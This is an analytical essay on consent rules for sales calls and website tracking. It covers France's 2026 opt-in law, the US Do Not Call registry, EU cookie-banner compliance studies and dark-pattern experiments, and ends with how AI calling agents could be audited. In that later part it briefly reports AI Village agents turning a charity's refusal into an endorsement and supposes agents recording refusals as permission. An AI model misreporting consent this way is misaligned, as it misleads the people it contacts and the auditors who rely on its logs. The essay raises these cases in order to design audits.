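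The call limits protect voters less than they appear to, because they apply to each caller and not to the total number of calls a voter receives. If the landline limit applied to mobiles, twenty campaigns and allied groups could make three calls each to the same person, who would receive sixty calls in thirty days and have to opt out twenty times. A limit on the total would solve this, but someone would have to count calls across rival organisations.

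In September, the FCC asked for public comments on a request to allow more political robocalls. AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) described the request as under consideration in early October, and The Dispute Index still listed it as pending on 20 October, two weeks before the elections.

### France changes the default

France's recent switch from opt-out to opt-in for sales calls is the nearest thing to a direct test of the two rules. Until August 2026, people who didn't want these calls had to put their number on a list called Bloctel, and over 5 million did.

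According to a deputy's question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, 40% of people registered on France's do-not-call list still got sales calls. The question also cited a 2020 investigation by the DGCCRF, the French consumer protection authority, which found breaches at more than half of nearly 800 businesses. The DGCCRF had mostly picked those businesses because of complaints, so the figure exaggerates how common breaches were, but it does show that many companies thought they could safely ignore the list. According to a bill before the Assemblée nationale, nearly half of those on the list complained of getting as many calls as ever.

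Parliament changed the default in June 2025, in article 13 of a law that was mainly about fraud against public subsidies, as Horesnyi-Perrel (2025), in *Une protection accrue des consommateurs*, explains. Since 11 August 2026, a company has needed a consumer's consent before it makes a sales call. Service Public's *Forbidden telephone canvassing* (2026), the government's own guide, describes what counts:

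- The company must ask a clear question about sales calls and identify the kind of goods or services it wants to call about.
- Consent lasts for at most a year, and silence does not renew it.
- People can withdraw at any time, even just by telling the caller.
- The company has to prove that it had consent.
- A contract that results from an unlawful call is invalid.

This is close to what the GDPR's definition of consent would require, with an expiry date added. A list of 5,329 marketing partners would not satisfy it. Making the contract invalid is a clever addition because it removes the caller's reason to call and works even if no inspector has discovered the violation.

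The exceptions are fairly wide, though. A company may call its own customers about offers connected with a current contract, so a mobile operator can keep offering them more expensive plans. Newspapers may sell subscriptions by phone. *Le baroud d'honneur* (Brosset, 2026), an article in the consumer magazine Que Choisir, also lists pollsters, charities, debt collectors and public services among the exceptions. Calls to businesses are still allowed, so a French plumber can still get sales calls at work.

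France bans cold calls in a few trades even if the person called has consented. The ban covers energy renovation, home adaptations for old age or disability, and vocational training, where callers have often tried to obtain public money.

Corbet (2026) reported in *France is banning unsolicited telemarketing calls starting next week* that companies can be fined up to €375,000 and individuals up to €75,000 for each unlawful call. A French industry group asked Brosset how a frozen-food delivery man was supposed to get consent from elderly customers who don't use computers. Corbet also quotes Morocco's employment minister, who estimated that the ban put 40,000 to 50,000 call-centre jobs there at risk. The senator behind the law, Pierre-Jean Verzelen, expected little effect on jobs in France, partly because most cold calls came from abroad.

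### What the French complaints can show

The consumer association UFC-Que Choisir surveyed 998 people in October 2025, ten months before France's consent rule for calls took effect. Brosset reports that 70% got at least one unwanted call a week on their mobile and 38% got one every day. On landlines the shares were 42% and 24%. Unwanted text messages were almost as common, even though France already required consent for those. That should have lowered expectations of how much the same rule would reduce calls.

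In the first month of the ban, people filed 16,000 reports about sales calls on SignalConso, the DGCCRF's complaints website, twice the earlier average (Chekiri, *16 000 signalements en un mois*, 2026). By the end of September, the total had reached 43,000 (Topalidou, *Cold-calling in France*, 2026). Some of the reports are from before the ban, because the DGCCRF counted from the beginning of August (Yaktu, *Démarchage téléphonique*, 2026).

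The DGCCRF warned against concluding that the ban had doubled the number of calls, because more reports need not mean more calls. People learned from heavy press and broadcast coverage of the new law that the calls were now illegal and where to complain. The law also gave more people grounds to report a call, since calling someone who had never joined Bloctel was usually lawful in July and unlawful in September.

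Reports are an even weaker measure of unwanted calls because only a tiny share of calls leads to one. France has roughly 54 million adults. If 38% of them got one call a day, as in the survey, that would be about 20 million calls a day and more than 1.2 billion in August and September. The 43,000 reports would then amount to about one for every 29,000 calls. Reports could double if people reported just one more call in every 29,000, and calls could halve without the DGCCRF being able to tell. Another survey like Que Choisir's would be much more informative than complaint counts.

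The ban has not stopped the calls. franceinfo's *En trois semaines, je suis à 49 appels* reports on Jordan, a 28-year-old from Rouen who logged his calls in a spreadsheet. He got none from 11 to 15 August, but then they resumed, and he had counted 49 within three weeks. He told the broadcaster that when he asked callers to delete his number, they rang back two or three hours later from a different one. One man's record can't show how common this is, but the pause in August suggests that some callers stopped to see whether the law would be enforced.

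At the end of November, the French deputy Delphine Batho argued that callers were still disobeying the law and asked for more inspectors and heavier penalties (Musset, 2026, *Démarchage téléphonique*). Germany's experience suggests that violations may continue for some time. Its regulator received nearly 80,000 complaints about unlawful sales calls in 2021, twelve years into a similar ban.

### Do Not Call and Canada's anti-spam law

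The American registry, which opened in 2003, started better than either. An early survey found that people who signed up went from an average of 30 telemarketing calls a month to 6. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers cited that result in 2009, along with another survey in which 77% of registered people had noticed a large drop. These figures rely on memory, and people tend to sign up after an unusually bad month, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. But these problems are unlikely to explain a drop of four-fifths. The registry let people opt out of calls from every seller at once, and it achieved most of what they wanted.

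The success did not last. Internet telephony made calls almost free and let callers display any number they liked, and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which runs the registry, rose to about 7 million in the year to September 2017. The registry still worked the same way, and the companies that had checked it kept doing so, but a new set of callers, many of them abroad, never intended to check it.

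Complaints have since fallen from 5 million in the 2021 financial year to about 2 million in 2024. But the call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. YouMail extrapolates from its own users and includes calls that people want, such as pharmacy reminders, so unlawful calls may well have fallen while the total stayed steady. People may also have stopped answering unknown numbers and given up on complaining. As in France, complaints alone cannot show whether unwanted calls have fallen.

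Canada's anti-spam law, in force since July 2014, requires businesses to have consent before sending commercial emails or texts, and allows fines of up to 10 million Canadian dollars. A year later, the security company Cloudmark reported that Canadians were receiving 29% less email and that spam sent from Canada had fallen by 37%. Cloudmark compared Canada before and after the law but had no comparison country, so its figures don't show how much of the change the law caused. The 29% figure also covers all email, including newsletters from shops that had lost track of which customers had consented.

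Both numbers fit the pattern of the Do Not Call Registry. Canadian businesses cut back because the regulator could fine them. Spammers in other countries had no more reason to obey the new law than the old one, and most spam has always come from abroad. Parliament had also planned to let individuals sue from July 2017, but the government suspended that provision after businesses protested. Enforcement has therefore depended on how many cases the regulator chooses to bring.

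### When a penalty deters

A little arithmetic explains most of this record. Suppose an unlawful call brings the caller an expected profit g, and that a call which leads to a successful claim costs the caller D. If the chance of such a claim is p, the call is worth making whenever g is greater than p × D. To deter it, the law therefore needs

p > g / D

If D is the TCPA's $500 and a typical sales call earns 10 cents, counting all the people who hang up, then p has to exceed 0.10 / 500, or 1 in 5,000, for the calls to lose money. A company that makes a million unlawful calls would earn $100,000, and it would lose all of that if 200 of the people it called collected $500 each, or if 67 collected $1,500 each.

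The standard of 1 in 5,000 is not hard to meet when people can identify and sue the company, because American courts allow one person to sue on behalf of everyone who got the same calls. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a jury in 2017 awarded $400 for each of about 51,000 calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. The judge tripled the award, so the satellite television company owed about $61 million. At 10 cents a call, those calls would have earned about $5,100.

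This is also why the dispute about lead sellers matters so much. A company that can be sued has a strong reason to get consent, and the cheapest way to get it is to buy it in bulk. Doing so reduces p to almost zero, even if the company makes just as many calls. Loopholes in the definition of consent therefore do the most damage among the companies that the law can deter.

If the caller hides behind a false number in another country, nobody knows whom to sue, so p is close to zero, and p × D stays close to zero even if D is large. Even finding the caller may not help. A shell company with $50,000 in the bank could make ten million calls and earn a $1 million profit, which its owners withdraw as it arrives. The company would owe $5 billion, but its victims could recover only the $50,000, or half a cent per call, compared with the owners' profit of 10 cents per call.

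The Wall Street Journal found in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 but had collected $6,790. Larger fines would not have deterred callers who were already not paying them.

Loupia's *Démarchage téléphonique* (2026) describes a company near Toulouse that was fined €75 for each of 3,377 calls about energy renovation, where the law allows up to €375,000. The total was about €253,000, and if the company earned 10 cents a call, it would have had to make 2.5 million calls to recover that. 24matins' *Démarchage téléphonique* (2026) reports that a second company, near Paris, was fined €92,107. The number of callers who are never fined matters more than the size of these fines. The DGCCRF polices all of French consumer law, and its *Rapport d'activité 2025* mentions action against about 15,000 businesses in the year.

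An AI agent costs less than a person in a call centre, so sales pitches that used to lose money may become profitable. If a more persuasive agent also raised the expected profit from 10 cents to $1 a call, a $500 penalty would deter callers only if at least one call in 500 led to a successful claim, ten times the rate needed before. Both profit figures are only illustrations, but AI agents do seem likely to raise the rate of claims needed for deterrence.

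By contrast, companies such as Meta and OpenAI are easy to find. If the law held providers responsible for calls that their agents make, per-call damages would affect them as they affected Dish. Grok Bot's terms instead make each customer the "caller of record". A woman who used the assistant to save perhaps $50 on a plumber could then owe $10,000 if it called twenty mobiles without valid consent. She would also be easy to find, but only the provider could check what the plumbers had agreed to.

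Some people run an agent on their own computer, using a freely downloadable model and a number that isn't theirs. Telephone companies have a better chance than courts of stopping them, because every call has to pass through a network. Brosset notes that since January 2026, French operators have had to hide the caller's number when a call from abroad displays a French mobile number they can't authenticate. Batho wants to study ways of disabling the numbers that unlawful callers use, which, like hiding numbers, would require nothing from the recipient.

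## Did websites obey the European cookie consent rules?

People notice unwanted calls, but mostly don't notice tracking on websites. The EU's consent rule for tracking is therefore a good test of what happens when the people a consent requirement protects can't tell whether anyone obeys it. Most websites have broken the rule in some way. They obey it more than they did in 2018, mainly in the parts that visitors can see.

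A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep track of what is in a shopping basket. Others carry an identification number that lets an advertising company recognise the same browser on thousands of sites and build a profile of the person using it.

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the law that also covers marketing calls, requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a person's device, unless the information is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. A website therefore needs consent for a tracker but not for a shopping basket. The rule was opt-out until 2009. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) traces the change to a scandal in which Sony music CDs secretly installed anti-piracy software on customers' computers.

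The directive uses the GDPR's definition of consent. A visitor therefore has to do something definite, such as clicking a button, and refusing has to be as easy as accepting. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent.

### From the click to the advertisers

Most sites with a banner get it from a company that sells consent-management software. In the advertising industry's standard system, the Transparency and Consent Framework, it works roughly like this:

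1. When the page loads, the software looks for a choice that the visitor made earlier.
2. If there isn't one, it shows the banner and waits for an answer.
3. It records the answer as a "consent string", a short code that lists the purposes and the companies the visitor agreed to.
4. Advertising companies with code on the page request the string, or receive it attached to other web traffic.
5. Each company checks whether the visitor agreed to its use of the data, and is supposed to do without the data if not.

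The last step relies on trusting the advertising companies. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) point out in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* that sites commonly contact these companies even after a visitor refuses, and leave it to them to discard what they receive. The same message can therefore contain both the refusal and the data that the visitor refused to share.

### What researchers found when they checked

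In September 2019, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues used a program to read the consent banners on 680 of Britain's 10,000 most visited sites (*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, 2020). All 680 used software from one of five leading suppliers. The researchers set three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, rejecting everything could take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

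Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent. Among sites that listed the companies receiving data, the median list had 315 names. Where sites described those companies, the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words, which would take half an hour to read.

Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, examined the consent that cookie banners recorded. They used a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, to check 22,949 European sites, and found 1,426 that used the advertising industry's consent framework. On 141 of those, the consent string, which stores the visitor's choice, recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything.

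The researchers then tried to refuse consent by hand on 560 of the sites. They found no way to refuse on 38. Of the 508 sites where they could test a refusal, 27 still recorded consent to every purpose. In total, 304 of the 560 sites had at least one suspected violation. By far the most common was having options selected in advance.

Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of whether sites obey a refusal, reported in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*. They started from a list of about 97,000 popular sites and used a crawler with trained language models to find and click each banner's buttons. Another model judged whether the sites' cookies were for analytics or advertising, which normally require consent. Of 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% still set such cookies after the crawler clicked it. Of 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4% set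 them before the crawler clicked anything.

The earlier study found that only about 5% of sites overrode a refusal. The results differ mainly because Matte and colleagues read the consent record, while Bouhoula and colleagues looked at the cookies. Among sites that used the industry's framework, the later study found that 81.9% of those with a reject button set tracking cookies after a refusal. The two studies are several years apart and cover different sites, but it seems that a site can record a refusal correctly and still track the visitor.

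The thousand most visited sites in each country were more likely than less visited sites to have a banner with a reject button, but 70% of them ignored users' rejections, compared with 56% of sites ranked around 100,000th.

Some violations may result from confusion. Regulators disagree about details, such as whether closing a banner counts as refusing (French regulators say it does, and Swedish regulators say it doesn't). Many site owners also don't know what all the code on their pages does. But confusion about the rules is a poor excuse for tracking people who have just clicked "reject all".

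### Has compliance improved?

Reject buttons have become much more common on cookie banners. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of websites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The archives miss many banners, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

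The 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues gives a better idea of the level of compliance because it covers 254,148 sites in 31 countries. Two-thirds of the sites had a banner, and 45% of the banners had a reject option on the first screen. Only 15% met the study's minimum conditions, which this time included making the accept and reject buttons about equally prominent. Prominence matters because design affects what people click. In Britain, 21% met the conditions, compared with 11.8% in the 2020 study, though the two studies used different samples and tests.

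The evidence is less clear on whether sites have become better at obeying a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues found that 55% of sites using the consent software Cookiebot ignored a refusal, down from 66% in a study about two years earlier. *The State of Cookie Compliance* (Churchill, 2026) reports that 30 of 70 sites still leaked data after a click on "reject". The sample is small, and the figure comes from ConsentStack, which offers its own compliance scanner.

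The law still seems to reduce tracking. Yu and colleagues visited the same 525 globally popular sites from ten countries and found 50.5% fewer connections to trackers from the EU countries than from elsewhere. Australia and California, which both have opt-out rules, had the most tracking. In Germany, leaving the banner unanswered cut the number of trackers by 48.5%, although this was checked on only 36 sites. Most sites break the rule, but many break it only in part, so it can still halve tracking.

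### What a crawler can't see

A crawler can read a consent banner, press its buttons, and record which cookies the browser receives and which companies it contacts, but it cannot detect what those companies do with the data on their own servers. Yu and colleagues note that a tracker gets nothing directly from a browser that never contacts it. A connection, however, does not prove that anyone kept the data. A crawler also cannot determine whether a real visitor understood the consent request.

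Crawlers also make mistakes. Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand and found that the crawler had wrongly flagged 5 of 54 sites for ignoring a refusal and had missed 29 others that did ignore one. A regulator would have to confirm each case before imposing a fine.

Most crawlers start each visit with an empty browser, while people browse with cookies left from earlier visits. According to *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), if a visitor accepts cookies on one site, their browser may go on sending those cookies to the tracking company from other sites, even before the visitor has answered the banners there. One acceptance can therefore undo several refusals elsewhere, and a crawler that clears its cookies between visits cannot detect this.

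### Fines and complaints

For the first few years after the GDPR took effect, regulators did little about tracking. That changed on 31 December 2021, when the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Both companies had let visitors accept cookies with one click but made them take several steps to refuse. Google then redesigned its banners across the EU.

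Other French sites seem to have responded by complying. Dimova and colleagues found that 16% more of them were compliant by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. They saw no similar increase when the CNIL published its recommendation on cookies, or when the grace period for following it ended. But these figures come from only 81 French sites, and one of the researchers works for the CNIL.

In May 2021 the campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, sent draft complaints to more than 500 websites, giving them a chance to fix their banners before it went to the regulators. It reported a 42% fix rate by August, but still filed 422 formal complaints. Among sites that used OneTrust, the software noyb had singled out, the share with a reject button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% by the end of 2022. The CNIL also issued fines during this period, so the increase can't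 all be attributed to noyb.

Nouwens and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2025 that a national history of fines made no difference to compliance, and that official guidance raised it by only 2.8 percentage points. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the French fine changed Google's banners in every EU country, including those whose regulators had never fined anyone. A comparison between countries would therefore miss much of the fine's effect. Following the same sites over time is a better test, although it cannot rule out other causes. Nouwens and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that fines don't work.

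In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. Google had shown advertisements among people's emails in Gmail without their consent, and had set advertising cookies without valid consent when people created accounts. Shein's website had set cookies as soon as visitors arrived, and kept setting them after visitors clicked "refuse all". Shein corrected its site during the proceedings. The long-run measurements stop in 2024, so they can't show whether other retailers corrected theirs.

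In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined the trade association IAB Europe €250,000 over the industry's consent framework, which the association runs. IAB Europe had argued that it merely published a technical standard. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the consent string can be personal data, and that IAB Europe shares responsibility for how the framework's members record people's preferences. The court said this responsibility does not automatically extend to what advertisers do with the data afterwards. A Brussels court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds in May 2025 but upheld the fine.

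The framework's rules changed while the case went on, and since 2023 they have required consent for personalised advertising. Companies could previously claim a "legitimate interest" instead. A more radical change, letting browsers signal people's choices automatically, looks less likely because, according to noyb, EU governments dropped the plan from their draft in June 2026.

### When refusing costs money

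Some sites let visitors refuse tracking only if they pay. This is still rare, and Nouwens and colleagues found a payment button on only 0.24% of banners overall and 2.3% in Germany, where it was most common. But Meta gave a large part of Europe's population this choice when it adopted the model for Facebook and Instagram in November 2023. At first it charged €9.99 a month on the web for a version without advertisements.

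Under the GDPR's preamble, consent isn't freely given if people cannot refuse "without detriment". *Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?* (2020) applies that principle to sites that shut out anyone who declines tracking. Yet *Tracking Walls, Take-It-Or-Leave-It Choices, the GDPR, and the ePrivacy Regulation* (2025), first published in 2017, concludes that the GDPR does not ban this practice outright. Publishers also have a fair point that journalism costs money and nobody is entitled to a free newspaper.

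European regulators have mostly ended up somewhere between these positions:

- The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, stated in April 2024 that large platforms will usually not get valid consent if paying is the only alternative. It urged them to offer a free version with less intrusive advertising.
- In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over its original version of the choice. This was under the Digital Markets Act, which applies only to the largest platforms. Meta later agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026.
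- An Austrian court ruled against the newspaper Der Standard in August 2025. Its readers could accept everything or subscribe, but could not agree to some purposes and refuse others.
- Britain's regulator accepts the model if the price is reasonable and people have a realistic choice.

AI agents could raise the same problem. A directory might list plumbers for free if they accept calls from agents, and charge the others £10 a month. For a plumber with plenty of work, that is an ordinary business decision, but if most customers find plumbers through that directory, the £10 is closer to a fee plumbers have to pay to avoid the calls.

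### Could outsiders audit an AI agent?

Researchers could measure this because anyone can visit a website, so Bouhoula and colleagues needed no permission to click "reject" 16,000 times. But an outsider can't listen in on 16,000 phone calls between agents and plumbers, and in most places it would be a crime to try. The plumber may have only a number in a list of recent calls. Since two-thirds of sites ignored refusals even though anyone could check, there is not much reason to expect better from agents that hardly anyone can check.

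Outsiders can study some phone calls too, because they can receive them. Researchers at North Carolina State University monitored more than 66,000 unused phone lines for eleven months and received nearly 1.5 million unsolicited calls. Researchers studying agents could set up a few dozen fictitious plumbing firms with websites and phone numbers. They would tell the first agent that called each firm never to call again, which is the equivalent of clicking "reject all" on a website, and then count the calls that followed.

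| What an auditor wants to know | Tracking on a website | Calls by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did it act before getting consent? | A crawler can check | A decoy number can check |
| Did it obey a refusal? | A crawler can check, with some errors | A decoy can refuse and wait |
| What did it tell real people? | The banner is public | Only recordings or the people called can show this |
| Where did the information go next? | Mostly hidden on companies' servers | Mostly hidden in the provider's systems |

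An agent might skip a decoy plumber with no customer reviews, and a decoy can't show how an agent treated a real plumber who was short of work. Private chats are even harder to check with decoys, because an agent may choose whom to write to based on details that a fictitious person lacks.

The usual reply is that agents can keep logs, and it is a good one because software can record everything it does far more easily than a human salesman can. Willison could reconstruct how an agent came to email Rob Pike only because AI Village publishes its agents' logs. A law could require providers to record who asked for each call, why the agent treated the recipient as having agreed, what both sides said, and whether the recipient refused further calls.

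But the consent string was also a log, and the cookie studies found two problems with it. Some sites recorded consent that nobody had given, and others apparently recorded a refusal and then ignored it. An agent could likewise record a plumber's polite "maybe another time" as permission to call again, much as the AI Village agents turned a charity's refusal into an endorsement. Or it could record the refusal correctly, but somewhere the next household's agent doesn't check.

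An audit would therefore have to compare the provider's log with evidence that the provider doesn't control. Phone companies' records would show calls missing from the log. Recordings would show whether people logged as saying "yes" had really agreed. The people called could say whether an agent had called again from another number. The auditor, not the provider, would have to choose which calls to examine.

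The sample could be fairly small. If agents disobey a share q of refusals, the chance that a random sample of n refusals includes at least one such case is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If agents disobey 5% of refusals, a sample of 60 refusals has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If they disobey 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. These sample sizes are almost the same whether the provider's agents make a hundred thousand calls a year or a hundred million. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises any violation in the sample, which is why the outside evidence matters.

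Keeping these logs intrudes on the privacy of the people they are meant to protect. A provider that records every call will hold millions of conversations with plumbers and neighbours who never signed up for its service. Some American states, including California, generally require everyone on a confidential call to agree to the recording, so the audit would need its own consent rule. Deleting most recordings after a few months and letting the auditor see only the sample would reduce the intrusion. For people who run agents on their own computers and keep no logs, decoys and telephone records may be the only check.

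Regulators may have far fewer companies to audit for agents than for websites. Hundreds of thousands of site owners set up their own banners, but Nouwens and colleagues found in 2025 that the software supplier made a large difference to compliance. Of the banners supplied by Shopify, which builds online shops, 65% met the minimum conditions, compared with 8% of those from CookieYes, one of the most widely used suppliers. If a few providers run most of the agents that call plumbers, a regulator could check most of the calls by auditing those few.

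## How far does the design of a request decide the answer?

A website that obeys every refusal can still get more people to agree by changing how it asks. A dark pattern is a design that steers people to a choice they would not otherwise make, and some work much better than others. In experiments with cookie banners, hiding the refusal behind an extra click changed people's answers a lot, while bright colours hardly mattered. There is less evidence about AI agents that ask for consent in conversation.

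Five kinds of dark pattern are common:

- Obstruction makes one answer harder to give, for example by putting "accept all" on the banner and the refusal behind a "settings" button.
- Ordering puts the answer that the company wants first.
- Highlighting makes that answer stand out, say with a blue button next to a grey one.
- Preselection fills in the answer, so that people have to act in order to refuse.
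- Nagging repeats the request until people give in.

Obstruction and nagging take up people's time even when they see what the company is doing, whereas anyone who notices a bright button can simply ignore it.

### An experiment with real cookie banners

The best evidence comes from *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025). Its final sample was 563 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant installed a browser extension that showed the researchers' own cookie banner, replacing the website's banner if there was one. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. When a banner was due on a new site, the extension picked one of six designs at random. It passed the person's answer on to the site when it could.

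When a plain banner showed every option during ordinary browsing, 61% of people accepted all cookies, 14% rejected them all, 22% closed the banner without answering, and 3% accepted only some types. On the assigned sites, where people seem to have paid more attention, 65% accepted, 24% rejected, and 8% closed the banner.

A revised version of the paper, published in January (Lin 2026), separates the effects of the different manipulations. The table gives these effects in percentage points for ordinary browsing.

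| Change to the banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide "reject all" behind settings | +1.7 | −9.3 | +6.0 |
| Hide "accept all" behind settings | −43.1 | +6.5 | +32.5 |
| Put "accept all" first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| Put "reject all" first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| Highlight "accept all" | −0.7 | −1.4 | +2.1 |

Hiding the reject button on a cookie banner cut refusals by about two-thirds. Most of the people it deterred closed the banner instead, and few accepted. American websites usually treat closing the banner as acceptance, but in the exit survey 52.2% of participants thought it meant rejecting cookies, 21.7% thought it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure. Many people who closed the banner therefore probably thought they had refused.

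Obstruction worked just as well in the other direction. When the researchers hid the "accept all" button, acceptance fell from 61% to about 18%, although finding it took only about four more seconds, worth 4 cents at the average American wage of $36 an hour. Some people may have been confused, since real websites don't hide that button. Even so, most people who accept cookies don't seem to care very much whether they do.

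### Which rule leaves people best off?

The researchers also wanted to compare rules that they had not tested, so they built a model of how people choose. Each option has a score u, which is how much the person likes the outcome minus the trouble of getting to it. The score for closing the banner depends on what the person thinks closing does. The chance that someone picks option k is

P_k = e^(u_k) / Σ_j e^(u_j)

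where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The researchers estimated the scores from the participants' choices and found three broad types of people. "Acceptors" (45%) like to accept everything, "rejectors" (18%) strongly dislike being tracked, and "discerners" (37%) mildly prefer to accept but are more willing to pick and choose.

For a rejector on the third day of the study who believes that closing the banner means refusing, rejecting has a score of 0 by definition and closing has a score of about 0.2. If the reject button is visible, the formula gives a 44% chance that this person clicks it and a 53% chance that they close the banner. If the button is hidden, having to open the settings lowers the score for rejecting to −2.65. The chance of rejecting then falls to 5%, and the chance of closing rises to 90%. A site that hides the button and treats closing as acceptance would therefore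 almost always track this person, despite their wish to refuse.

The researchers converted the scores to dollars by valuing the time each person spent on the settings click according to their income. The table shows the estimated benefit per person per week under different rules. Only the differences between the figures are meaningful, because the model's zero point is arbitrary.

| Rule | Everyone | Acceptors | Discerners | Rejectors |
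|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal hidden, closing means accepting (common in the US) | $2.03 | $2.69 | $3.43 | −$2.63 |
| All options visible, closing means refusing (the EU norm) | $2.58 | $2.66 | $3.28 | $0.91 |
| All options visible, closing means accepting | $2.65 | $2.92 | $3.63 | −$0.12 |
| The same, and everyone knows what closing means | $2.89 | $3.10 | $3.73 | $0.60 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | $6.63 | $6.94 | $7.01 | $5.03 |

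Among the model's rules that ask people site by site, people did best on average when silence counted as acceptance. This result is awkward for supporters of consent rules. Silence is not consent under the GDPR, so the model's best banner would be unlawful in Europe.

The advantage over the EU norm is only 7 cents a week, and it comes at the expense of rejectors, who lose $1.03 while acceptors gain 26 cents and discerners 35 cents. If tracking people without their agreement wrongs them, it is not obvious that small gains to others make up for it. The estimate also depends on what people believe about closing the banner, and the paper's description of the model swaps the two survey shares. This is probably a slip in the text, but if the shares were also swapped in the calculation, the 7-cent advantage would disappear.

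The result doesn't support opt-out rules in general, either. Silence should count as acceptance in this model because most participants wanted to accept. Few people want sales calls, so the same reasoning would favour an opt-in rule for them. Many of the things an AI agent might ask its user may have no clear majority answer. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which 203 Americans decided which data an imagined future assistant could share with which apps. Few requests got the same answer from nearly everyone, and the same person would often share their location with one app but not another.

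Banning manipulative banners helped much less than getting rid of banners altogether. A banner that showed every option was worth about 60 cents a week more than the usual American design. Letting people choose once in their browser was worth about another $3.70, even compared with a plain banner that everyone understood. A browser that rejected all cookies for everyone would also have been worth more than any banner, at $4.98.

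Most of this gain is time saved. Participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a plain banner and visited 53 different sites a week, which comes to about six and a half minutes a week. That assumes a new banner on every site every week, but many sites remember their visitors' answers. Lin calculates that a plain banner would do as well as a single choice only if people valued their time at as little as $3.10 an hour. By the same arithmetic, the single choice would still be better if people saw new banners on only about five of the 53 sites.

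According to Lin's website, browser-level controls have a 150% advantage over banning manipulative designs. That percentage depends on an arbitrary zero point, so the dollar figures are a better guide.

### What people's choices reveal about their preferences

At a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026, the economist Ginger Jin praised the paper's experiment but was surprised that so many people accepted cookies. She asked whether they were afraid that websites would stop working properly if they refused (Jin 2026). The exit survey gives some support to this explanation. Among people who had accepted all cookies, 38.6% mentioned trust in the website, 21.9% mentioned convenience, and 17.6% wanted the site to function well. People who accept cookies to keep a site working may not want the tracking at all.

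Jin also doubted that the market would correct itself. People can't see what a website does with their data after they click, so they may never learn that a banner tricked them. A browser setting might not solve the problem either, because websites could respond with new pop-ups or with fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its settings instead of a cookie. Jin noted that companies had made such changes after Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people.

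About 44% of people agreed to Apple's request as of 2024, whereas two laboratory studies of plain cookie banners found agreement rates of 77% and 83%. Farronato and colleagues point out that Apple's wording discourages sharing and that data from phones may be more sensitive. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the same person might agree to one request and refuse a similar one.

The sample is another weakness. All the participants had agreed to install an extension that recorded their browsing in exchange for $7.50, and people who strongly dislike tracking would probably have declined. To check this, the researchers surveyed 320 of the participants, 471 other Americans and 471 Europeans in autumn 2025. The three groups had similar views on privacy, and 95.3% of respondents preferred a banner with a visible reject button to one without. But all the respondents were recruited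 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, so the survey left out people who won't answer questions about themselves for money.

The model also leaves out effects on other people. One person's data can help a company guess things about people who never shared theirs, and observing the first person's choices can't show how much this harms the others.

### Earlier experiments

Farronato and colleagues had to decide which banner was neutral before they could say what people really wanted, and choosing a different banner can produce a very different answer. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues tested consent notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% would actively consent to cookies from other companies if nothing were preselected and visitors had to agree to each purpose separately, as they took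 the GDPR to require.

The figures of 61% for Americans and fewer than 0.1% for Germans measure how much trouble people will take as well as whether they want tracking. A visitor who had to tick several boxes for no obvious benefit would probably just ignore the notice.

Utz and colleagues also found that nudging had a substantial effect, but their nudges included pre-ticked boxes. Unlike a bright button, a pre-ticked box changes what happens to people who do nothing, which may explain why their result differs from the later finding that highlighting did very little.

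Alongside their 2020 survey of British websites, Nouwens and colleagues ran an experiment with a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into sites people visited in daily life. Removing the reject button from the first screen increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and showing more detailed choices there reduced it by 8 to 20 points. The experiment had only 40 participants, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but making refusal harder again had a large effect.

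For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered Americans a dubious identity-theft protection plan and varied the design of the offer. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% signed up. A mild version, which labelled acceptance as "recommended" and made declining take an extra step, raised this to 25.8%. An aggressive version made people who tried to decline sit through several more screens, and 41.9% signed up. Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a company that cares about its reputation has reason to stop at the mild one, and its customers may never realise they were manipulated.

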